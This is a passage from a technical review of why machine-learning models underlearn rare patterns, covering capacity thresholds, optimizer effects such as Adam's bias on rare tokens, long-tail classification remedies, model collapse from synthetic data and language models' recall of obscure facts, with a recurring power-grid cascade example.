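| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. Each person's five attributes take about 46 bits, so all 320,000 people take about 15 million. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found models can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for this model. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the model evidently used its capacity for web text instead.

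Recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues extended the run at 20% to 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, also recalled almost nothing at the same share after about 200 exposures to each.

Another comparison kept the number of exposures at roughly 400 per biography and changed only the amount of web text around them. Recall was 87% when biographies made up 80% of the text, 40% when they made up 40%, and 0.5% when they made up 20%. The 20% run had 32 billion more tokens of web text than the 40% run. Adding ordinary data can thus push a rare pattern below the threshold even when no examples of it are removed.

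Just above the threshold, learning was possible but slow. The training time needed to reach 40% recall grew at least exponentially as the share fell. A pattern near the threshold may therefore be impractical to learn, even if the best possible model would include it.

Limited capacity or data can also prevent a model from learning a general rule, even though a rule doesn't require memorising every case. Gu and colleagues tested models on calculating the slope of a line through two points, with coordinates from 0 to 99. There are 99 million such problems, and a typical training run contained fewer than 3.5 million of them, yet the model reached 60% accuracy on random problems, so it had learned a procedure. Models learned this procedure only when they were large enough or the share of mathematical text was high enough.

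They saw the same thing when models had to find the largest of 30 numbers. Although there are 10^60 possible lists, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, repeated many times. It failed when mathematical text made up a smaller share of its training data. So a model may need very few distinct examples of a rule, but still need them to make up a large enough share of its data.

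### How far down a larger model reaches

To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and made the whole collection 1% of the training text. For each model size, they identified the most common group on which recall was below 80%. The threshold frequency fell as model size to the power −1.152. The loss on web text gave a = 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of −1.283, which is reasonably close for such a simple theory.

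With these exponents, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 to 19 times rarer. Learning facts 1,000 times rarer takes a model roughly 220 to 400 times larger. Released language models follow a similar power law when Wikipedia page views are used to estimate how frequent a fact is.

The theory also suggests ways to help a small model, one of which is to discard some of the data. When 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4% of facts. Gu and colleagues then discarded 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the total share at 20%, and recall rose to 39.8%. When they discarded only 37.5%, recall was 1.2%. The model did better with fewer facts because each remaining fact appeared often enough to exceed the threshold.

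Another remedy is to state the same facts in fewer words, so that each appears more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues supplemented a set of real Wikipedia biographies with short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When the entries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, each fact was about three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Performance on other tasks fell by no more than the limit they had set, about two percentage points.

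Too much repetition can reduce recall, though. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted facts into training text between 10 and 10,000 times each. Recall rose at first and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had never seen the inserted facts. The best number of repetitions was lower for larger models and higher for larger datasets. The study used fixed templates for the inserted statements and multiple-choice questions to test recall, so overfitting to a particular wording may account for some of the decline. Copying the same few cascade records thousands of times could cause a similar problem.

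### Why rare classes learn slowly

The capacity argument assumes that training finds the best model. Plain gradient descent can take a very long time to do that for rare patterns. In a simple case that Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use to explain the problem, each class has its own parameter, and the error left after t steps is

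(1 − απ)^t

times the initial error. Here π is the frequency of the class and α is the step size. The step size can't be much larger than one over the frequency of the commonest class without making training unstable. At that setting, the commonest class is finished in one step, while a class 1,000 times rarer needs about 700 steps just to halve its error.

For a simple classifier trained on log loss, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(πt), where π is the class's frequency and t is training time. A class 1,000 times rarer therefore takes 1,000 times longer to reach the same loss. The minimum of the loss is still in the right place, but training hasn't reached it yet.

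Researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and divided the words into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the optimizer most developers use for language models, made progress on all ten.

To check that frequency was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues took a standard dataset with about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that the new classes made up half the data. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam learned both. The gap also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so it didn't come from rare classes being absent from small batches.

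Adam helps because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a parameter has tiny gradients because its class is rare, the division makes its steps larger. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, ignores the size of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. In the classifier that Kunstner and colleagues analysed, sign descent learns rare and common classes at the same speed.

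*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) estimates how training time depends on vocabulary size for a model that predicts the next word from the current one. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to train an accurate model grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number of steps grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes it about 100 times faster for common vocabulary sizes. This advantage is specific to such heavy-tailed distributions. Gradient descent scales better when rare words are even rarer and common words dominate.

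Developers notice when language models learn rare words slowly, because those words together make up much of the text. A single rare regime in an otherwise ordinary dataset is easier to overlook. Kunstner and colleagues point out that when one class makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, the second contributes little to the average loss, however slowly the model learns it.

Newer optimizers may narrow the gap further. Muon adjusts a matrix of parameters at once and gives equal weight to the independent directions in its update, so common patterns don't dominate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon and Adam both learned common facts well, but Muon did better on rare ones. In their 160-million-parameter language model, Muon most helped the parts that researchers think store associations between facts.

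### When Adam settles too low

The way Adam speeds up learning of rare classes can also leave them with too little probability, as Kar (2026) explains in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. When a rare token appears, it produces a large gradient, which immediately raises the running average and so shrinks the upward step. During the long gap before the token appears again, the average decays and the small downward steps grow. The upward and downward steps then no longer balance at the token's true frequency.

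Kar solves a simplified version, a close relative of Adam called RMSProp with events at regular intervals. In the limit of long gaps, the probability it settles on, as a fraction of the true one, is

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β)/(pB),

where p is the event's frequency, B is the number of examples in each update and β controls how slowly the running average fades. For the example grid with 32 hours per update and β = 0.95, κ is about 1.6. The model settles on a probability of about 0.00066 instead of 0.001. With β = 0.999 it would be less than 1% too low. Changing the learning rate makes no difference, because it scales the upward and downward steps equally.

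Unlike the slow learning of gradient descent, this is an error in the frequencies themselves, and it can be severe. In a small language model that Kar trained with Adam at β = 0.95, the predicted probabilities of the rarest tokens were on average about a fifteenth of their frequencies in the data. Raising β to 0.999 almost removed the bias. When rare events arrived at random rather than regular intervals, the bias for the very rarest was considerably larger than the formula predicts.

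Large language models mostly avoid the problem during their main training because each update covers millions of tokens. With four million tokens per update and β = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune with small batches, as they might to adapt a model to a short record of grid failures. Kar has not tested whether the effect is measurable in large models. Using Muon doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, since the usual implementation still trains the output layer with Adam.

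### What scale removes

More data from the same source reduces the small-sample bias in proportion to the number of rare events recorded. It also makes any particular kind of event less likely to be missing, but the total missing mass may hardly shrink. Kalai and Vempala note that when frequencies follow a power law, the share of items that occur exactly once often stays about the same as the dataset grows, because new rare items keep appearing.

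A model with limited capacity can leave out a pattern whose share of the data is below a threshold. A longer log with the same mix of hours doesn't change that share, so it won't bring the pattern above the threshold, but a larger model can learn it. More training time lets gradient descent catch up on rare classes, but it won't add a pattern that the best model of that size would leave out, and it doesn't change the point where Adam settles. Larger batches move that point closer to the true frequency.

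### Rare dynamics that share laws with common ones

Results about invented birthdays may not apply to power grids. Gu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the rare and common data share no information. Random birthdays meet this assumption because no other text helps predict them, but a cascade does not, because it obeys the same physics as normal operation.

If the same bits describe both normal hours and cascades, they lower the loss on both, and the model would learn them from the normal hours alone. How common cascades are then affects only whether the model learns the additional bits that nothing else uses, such as the setting at which a particular safety device disconnects a generator.

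Cascades also have much in common, and whether a model learns a rule depends on the combined frequency of all the cases that use it. Every slope problem helped to teach the same procedure, whereas each invented person had to appear often enough to be learned separately. In the experiment with 320,000 biographies, learning began when each biography made up about a millionth of the training text. The example cascade takes up one hour in 1,000. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the threshold for learning depends on how much else there is to learn, but they suggest that even a small model might have room for the general course of a cascade. It is more likely to leave out the many unusual variants.

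However, predicting normal hours may not require the exact law. For example, the heat that a current produces in a power line grows with the square of the current. If the power line normally carries between 60% and 70% of its rated current, a straight-line approximation fitted at the midpoint matches the true curve to within 1% over that range, so a model with limited capacity would gain little accuracy by storing anything more elaborate. At 150% of the rated current, the same approximation is about 32% too low. The extra bits that would correct it improve predictions only during overloads, so the threshold still applies to them. A shortage of data can cause the same error in a model with plenty of capacity, because measurement noise of 1% would hide the difference between the two formulas on every normal day.

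Whether shared laws help therefore depends on how precisely data from ordinary operation determine them. A grid whose load regularly varies widely provides evidence about the curve that a grid with a steady load doesn't, even if neither has ever had a cascade. Gu and colleagues' experiments don't measure this benefit, because they varied how often a task appeared but not how much it had in common with the rest of the data.

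Shared laws help less with predicting how often cascades occur. Correcting a tenfold underestimate of their overall rate saves about 2p bits per prediction and takes only a few bits of capacity, so the rate has roughly the same threshold as a single fact. Predicting which hours are dangerous takes many more bits of capacity, most of which are useful only in the hours before a cascade.

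## Experiments where the true frequencies are known

LeBrun and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether language models give rare sentences too little probability, using an artificial language in which the probability of every sentence is known. They trained GPT-2 models and one LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, from scratch on a million sentences from this language. They then computed the probability of 500,000 fresh sentences under each model and under the language itself.

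The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Since the missing probability had not gone to common sentences, LeBrun and colleagues looked for it in altered versions of the test sentences. They made these by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens at random, up to 30 times per sentence. Sentences with few changes got about the right probability. Those with many changes got too much, as did random strings of tokens.

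Over a run with 30 million sentences, the underestimation shrank and then levelled off, and it remained worst for the rarest sentences. After about five passes over the original million sentences, the networks assigned almost exactly the true probability to every sentence in the training set, rare or common, so they were able to represent the right probabilities. The error was confined to sentences they hadn't seen.

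### An average that can only be negative

Part of this result would hold for any imperfect model. Write L(x) for the true probability of a sentence and M(x) for the new model's. Over sentences drawn from the true language, the average log ratio is

Σ L(x) ln(M(x)/L(x)) = −KL(L‖M),

which is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Because ln z is never more than z − 1, the sum is at most Σ M(x) − Σ L(x), and that can't be above zero when the true probabilities sum to one. It reaches zero only if M and L agree on every sentence. A model with any errors at all, in whatever direction, will therefore underestimate on average.

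The average log ratio reveals little about how a model treats the rare regime. In the grid example, the earlier model puts the chance of a cascade at 0.01 instead of 0.001, which is ten times too high. Yet its average log ratio is −0.0067, which counts as underestimation by this measure.

The KL argument doesn't require the error to grow as sentences get rarer. Sentence length could explain that growth, because long sentences are usually improbable. If a model's log probability is 0.1 nats too low on every word, it understates the probability of a 10-word sentence by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 40-word sentence by a factor of 55, even though its error per word is the same.

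LeBrun and colleagues checked in an appendix whether compounding alone explains the errors on long sentences. They multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and found that the actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so compounding is not the whole cause. Because the check compares sentences of different lengths, it doesn't establish that rarer sentences have larger errors than more common sentences of the same length.

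### The right total on the wrong sentences

Even growth with rarity at a fixed length would not prove that the tail as a whole has too little probability. Sort the sentences into groups by their true probability. Within a group B, the average log ratio is exactly

ln(M(B)/L(B)) − KL(L_B‖M_B),

where L(B) and M(B) are the group's total probabilities, and L_B and M_B are the distributions of sentences within it. The first term is a frequency error for the group. The second can only pull the average down, and it probably pulls harder in the rare groups, which contain enormous numbers of sentences with hardly any examples.

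Suppose cascades in the example grid can take 100 equally likely courses. A model assigns cascades the correct total probability of 0.001 but spreads it evenly over 1,000 courses, 900 of which never happen. Every real cascade then gets a tenth of its true probability, so the log ratio is −2.30. The log ratio would be the same if the model had underestimated the frequency of cascades tenfold, but here q is correct and the model is wrong about the dynamics.

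One way to tell the two apart is to generate sentences from the new model and score them under the true language. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) includes such a test in a small replication of LeBrun and colleagues' experiment. The true language was a one-layer LSTM trained on image captions, and the new models learned from 10,000 sentences. Again, the new models gave real sentences too little probability and damaged ones too much.

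The scores are perplexities, the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a higher score means less probable text. The standard model had a perplexity of 22.6 on real sentences. The true language's perplexity on such sentences can't be higher than that, apart from chance, because no model can have a lower average log loss than the true probabilities. The sentences that the new model generated had a perplexity of 31.6 under the true language, so they were less probable than real sentences. This suggests that the new model gave the tail too much probability in total and put much of it in the wrong places.

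Some of this spreading is unavoidable, because a calibrated model has to assign some probability to sentences it hasn't seen. Even an ideal estimator would have shown "underestimation" in LeBrun and colleagues' test. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of five symbols in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. The networks learned to combine evidence from exact and partial matches to the current context, and their predictions came close to those of the Bayes-optimal estimator, which makes the best possible predictions from the same data.

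Attempts to get rid of the gibberish can make matters worse for a rare regime. The replication's alternative loss multiplies the log loss on each token by

p / (γ + (1 − γ)p),

where p is the model's own probability for that token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Training thus pays less attention to tokens that the model finds surprising. This brought the perplexity of the generated text down to 26.9 with no loss of fit to real sentences. On the example grid, though, with γ = 0.1 and q at 0.001, a cascade would produce only about 1% of the usual correction, and the normal hours would drive q towards zero. The paper sets a minimum for the weight, which would stop the fall but leave q too low.

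A more common remedy is to cut off improbable words during generation. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) interprets this as removing the probability that a model assigns to text outside the true language. The cutoff also removes genuine continuations that fall below it, so they never appear, however many samples are drawn.

### Real text and controlled counts

Although the true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, the frequencies in the training data can be counted. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) counted which tokens followed a given context in the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia language models. A model with unlimited capacity would minimise its training loss by predicting these frequencies.

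In a sample balanced across lengths and frequencies, the model's distribution was within 0.0056 of the counts for a fifth of the contexts, measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. That is very close by most standards, but a model this close could still omit a continuation with a probability of 0.001 altogether, since the omission alone adds only 0.001 to the distance.

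Many of the worst mismatches were on contexts that occurred once or twice. Izzo attributes much of this to the counts, because a single example says little about what else might have followed. The other group is harder to explain away. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model did worst where many different continuations were possible, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the variety of continuations and the distance. One fragment of computer code that introduces a new variable name appeared 14,151 times, and the distance was still 0.79. The model's distribution was also more spread out than the data, as in the artificial languages. (The two largest Pythia models had a faulty initialisation, so their exact figures may be off.)

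Unlike the previous two experiments, *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) changed how often something occurred while keeping the rest fixed. It used probabilistic automata, simple machines that move from state to state and emit a symbol at each step. The paper introduces a way to sample a training set in which a chosen symbol or state occurs an exact number of times, without altering the machine's probabilities.

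When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues set the count of a symbol themselves, the models' error on that symbol fell as the count rose. In an uncontrolled comparison of rare and common symbols, the error instead rose with the count at first, peaking near 250 occurrences, because the machines that seldom produced a symbol were easier to learn.

The same kind of confounding could exaggerate or hide an effect in LeBrun and colleagues' data, where rare sentences differ from common ones in vocabulary and structure as well as length. The synthetic biographies described earlier avoid it, since chance alone decided which facts were common. Training on the biographies still involves noise from sampling, but Snæbjarnarson and colleagues removed that noise in their automata experiments by training on the full probabilities of the next symbol, and rare patterns were still harder to learn.

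Extra examples don't always help much. One of the automata required the model to keep track of whether the number of b's so far was odd or even. As examples of this pattern accumulated, a transformer's error levelled off, while an LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that level.

### What image classification had already found

Researchers in image recognition had worked on rare classes for years before these experiments. Their datasets have known class frequencies, and a few classes often contain most of the images.

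Feldman used such data to explain why accurate networks memorise labels. Here, a model memorises an example if it predicts the label after training with the example and probably wouldn't have done so without it. Suppose that in a set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 kinds of subject appear exactly twice. The Good–Turing method then estimates the chance that the next photograph belongs to a kind seen exactly *once* at about 2 × 1,000/10,000, or 20%. A learner that treats single examples as noise loses its only information about a fifth of future cases. It has no way to predict which kinds will recur, so it may have to memorise all the single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

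*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. More recently, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorised examples can also support predictions about new combinations of rare features. If the same holds for a grid model, one that had memorised one relay fault and one transformer fire might be able to use both examples to predict what happens when the two occur together.

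An image network's bias against rare classes can come from its final layer. The early layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the final layer, the classifier, turns those features into class scores. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) trained the two parts separately. The best features came from ordinary sampling, in which each image counts equally and common classes dominate. Retraining just the classifier on balanced classes, or rescaling its weights, was then enough to improve recognition of the rare ones. A network may therefore have learned to recognise a rare regime well even when it almost never predicts that regime.

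Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct those answers with a single subtraction. If f_y(x) is the score for class y on input x, and π_y is the frequency of that class in the training data, the adjusted model picks the class with the largest

f_y(x) − τ ln π_y,

where τ is a setting usually near 1. The aim is to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the separate classes. A forecaster who always says "normal" on the example grid is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but has a balanced error of 50%.

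Suppose the grid's readings now carry some information, and in one hour a good model estimates a 2% chance of a cascade. With τ = 1, the adjustment adds 6.9 to the score for a cascade and almost nothing to the score for a normal hour. This is equivalent to dividing 0.02 by 0.001 and 0.98 by 0.999, which gives 20 for a cascade and 0.98 for a normal hour, so the prediction is a cascade. The adjusted scores correspond to a 95% chance of a cascade, even though 49 out of 50 such hours would end normally.

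Logit adjustment is better understood as a decision rule. On this grid it triggers an alarm whenever the model's probability exceeds 0.001, which is the right policy if missing a cascade is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who weighs these errors differently can choose another threshold and keep the original 2% as the forecast.

The adjustment also assumes that rare classes look the same in use as they did in training. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of examples may not cover the variety within a class, and shifting the scores cannot supply the missing variety. The class frequencies implied by a network's predictions also may not match those in the data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimated the implied frequencies from the predictions and corrected for those instead, which raised the accuracy of a range of existing methods by 0.2 to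 1.7 percentage points.

Stronger corrections for rare classes can reduce accuracy on common ones. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports results on a benchmark whose most common class has 100 times as many training images as its rarest. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

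### Why reweighting can fade

One way to give rare cases more weight in training is to multiply their loss by a large number. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this on networks that classified images of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights made a large difference early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, they could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed on 78%.

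The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training image. As its confidence grows, all the losses approach zero, and even a loss multiplied by 256 stays tiny. For simple networks, earlier theory had shown that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so its position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* later gave a more general theoretical account. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters or a technique called batch normalisation restored some of the weighting's effect, but the strength of that effect then depended on an unrelated setting.

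In the earlier calculation, counting each cascade 100 times did raise its predicted probability to about 9%. The weights had an effect there because the example assumed identical readings before good hours and bad ones, so no network could fit every outcome. Weights should also keep their effect in next-token prediction, since the same words can have many continuations. But if a developer trains a large network for many passes on a short record of detailed readings, the network can memorise each hour separately, and extra weight on the cascades might then have very little effect.

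### Training on a model's own output

Small losses in the tail can become permanent when models learn from data that other models generated. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training successive generations of models on such data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they identified two causes: a finite sample leaves out improbable outcomes, and a model may be unable to represent the true distribution.

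*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first cause with a die. If ten rolls don't include a 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. The same can happen on the example grid. If the first model estimates q from 1,000 real hours, and each later model estimates it from 1,000 hours generated by the model before it, the chance that the estimate of q has reached zero is 37% for the first model, 53% for the second and 84% for the tenth. Two regimes that each took up half the time would both survive for about 1,400 generations on average.

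The average of q over all such chains stays at 0.001, so in the 16% of chains where cascades survive to the tenth model, q averages about 0.006, six times too high. In the other chains, a neural network's q would probably stay slightly above zero, because a network seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero. But its training data would contain no cascades from which to learn how they unfold.

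Shumailov and colleagues proved that a bell curve becomes narrower and narrower when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Fitting the curve to 100 samples by maximum likelihood gives, on average, 99% of the true variance. At that rate, 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. Outcomes more than one original standard deviation above the mean are then about a third as likely as they were at the start, and those more than three above it are less than 1/3,000 as likely.

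Sampling methods can speed this up. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that many ways of generating text favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model's output would overrepresent the most typical text. If the first grid model always generated the most likely kind of hour, the second model's training data would contain no cascades.

These chains discard the real data after the first step, but developers can keep them. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping some of the human-made data as a remedy.

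Training each model on all the data so far works in the grid example because each new batch of generated hours makes up a smaller share of the total and can shift q less. The chance variation in q stays within about 1.3 times that from the original log, however many generations follow, and the estimate can't fall to zero as long as the original log contains a cascade. If new data replaces the old instead, the variation is more than three times that from the original log by the tenth model.

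Experiments with larger language models are broadly consistent with this. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with generated text making up as much as half of the training data. Modest shares of generated text worked well, but larger shares were riskier. A rise of more than 50% in calibration error reliably preceded a loss of accuracy, so it is a useful warning sign. However, an overall calibration figure could easily miss the disappearance of a regime that takes up one hour in 1,000.

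Keeping the old data also can't restore a regime they never contained. In the 37% of cases where the original 1,000-hour log has no cascade, a chain that preserves the log will still have none. Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that quality or diversity declines unless each generation gets enough fresh real data. When a regime is missing from the first log, only new observations can help.

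## Recall of rare facts in language models

The largest language models are too expensive to retrain on artificial data, but researchers can test them with questions. If rarity weakens learning, the models should do worse on obscure facts than on famous ones. However, it is hard to know how often a given fact appeared in the training data.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models with public training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The questions with few documents weren't inherently harder, since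 people who could see the relevant background text did best on them. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model on the remaining data. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the higher accuracy.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

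Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Looking up a passage and adding it to the prompt, known as retrieval, helped far more than increasing model size. With retrieval, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided GPT-3 on those questions. Over the whole set, retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but made another 10% wrong, mostly where the passage didn't contain the answer.

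### Size and topic frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combine model size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service compared the title, authors, year and other details of 8,913 references with library records, and another model judged their relevance. In a check against 301 human ratings, the service agreed 94% of the time and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

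For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve is an S shape, or sigmoid: nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top.

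For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.25 on a topic with 1,000. To reach 0.35 on the smaller topic, the model would have to grow by a factor of 10^(0.46/1.48), or about 2, to 143 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore roughly makes up for a topic being ten times rarer.

Size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance across the 16 models. Within single model families they explain 74% to 94%, although each family had only three to six models. Much of the remaining 40% across all models presumably comes from differences in training. Two 8-billion-parameter models from different developers scored 0.32 and 0.05.

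Where recall was lowest, models filled the gaps with whatever was common. Eight of the smallest model's nine references for political science were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another model cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by interference. In their account, a network represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more facts to represent than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and looking up one fact also brings in a little of the others. This noise shrinks as the model grows, because two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 for 40,000. The model recalls a fact when the strength of the fact's own representation, which grows with how often the fact came up in training, exceeds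 the noise.

They offer this as motivation for the formula, not as a derivation, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The theory of threshold frequency, for instance, also implies that larger models recall rarer facts. The two accounts differ on facts that fall below the threshold. If capacity is the limit, the best model stores nothing about these facts, whereas if interference is the limit, the model stores them too weakly to recall them, though a better prompt might still elicit them.

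### What topic size measures

The formula's weak point is S. A topic with more works may repeat each of its facts more often, but it also contains more facts, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S can't separate the two. This matters because the models chose which references to give. Suppose a model could recall 5% of the works on every topic. It would know about 60,000 real works on climate change and could easily list ten, but it would know only one or two of the 32 works on rural school dropout. Its score on the second topic would be far lower even if the individual works were no rarer.

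The same ambiguity may explain why the new formula seems to conflict with the biography experiments. In those experiments, a model had to be 220 to 400 times larger to learn facts 1,000 times rarer. Under the new formula, a model has to be only about nine times larger to cover a topic 1,000 times smaller. The two results would agree if each work came up only about 2.3 to 2.5 times as often in a topic ten times larger. That is plausible, since new papers on a subject mostly add new facts.

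Citation counts are a better test of repetition. The references that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for one with 405 billion. Across ten models, the median was about 2.2 times lower for each tenfold increase in size. Larger models therefore seem to recall rarer references, and not only on large topics.

Large language models still have trouble recalling facts about rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the fitted range, which ends at 405 billion. Averaging scores over topics hides such gaps, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*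 finds the same problem in evaluation practice more widely.

### Facts that have to be stored

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, later cut to 1,311 to remove ambiguous ones. The hardest cover facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited researchers. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance. The choice of questions somewhat inflated that fit, because Li sorted them into tiers using six reference models of increasing size and dropped about 15% because a larger reference model had missed a question that a smaller one got right.

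On many benchmarks, newer models match older ones several times their size, and by one estimate capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If recall of rare facts had followed that trend, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that relies heavily on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more skill into the same number of parameters, but not more rare facts such as founding years.

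A subject's fame doesn't much help models recall specific facts about it either. For prominent entities, the models got 73% of names right but only 47% of years. For obscure ones, they got 30% of names and 26% of years. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but very few give the year it opened. Li concludes that each specific fact needs its own mentions. By the same logic, a model could know a good deal about a famous blackout from the news and still not know the relay setting that started it, if only one technical report gave the number.

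### When common facts crowd out rare ones

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because it resembles more common facts. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may answer Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" affects the answer more than "singer" does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Many training sentences combine some shared text with one detail and lead to answer A, while a few combine the same text with a different detail and lead to answer B. An overshadowed model gives answer A even when the prompt contains the second detail.

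Overshadowing is closer to the problem of regimes than forgetting a birthday is. In the example grid, the shared text corresponds to all the readings that look alike in normal hours and in cascades, and the detail corresponds to one voltage reading that marks a cascade. An overshadowed model would fall back towards what the other readings suggest, a 99.9% chance of a normal hour. It would make a frequency error even though its input included the voltage reading that marks the cascade.

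Zhang and colleagues trained models on synthetic sentences in which the common kind appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the rare kind. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. It also rose with model size, and as the distinguishing detail became a smaller part of the sentence. The last result is a concern when the distinguishing detail comes from a single sensor among hundreds.

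That last finding is hard to reconcile with the studies of real facts, in which larger models recall more of the rare ones, but the measures differ. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt by its success rate on the common prompt. They used small datasets built to make the common and rare prompts conflict. In ordinary training, larger models evidently gain more from their extra capacity than they lose to overshadowing. That balance could be worse for a regime that looks almost exactly like normal operation.

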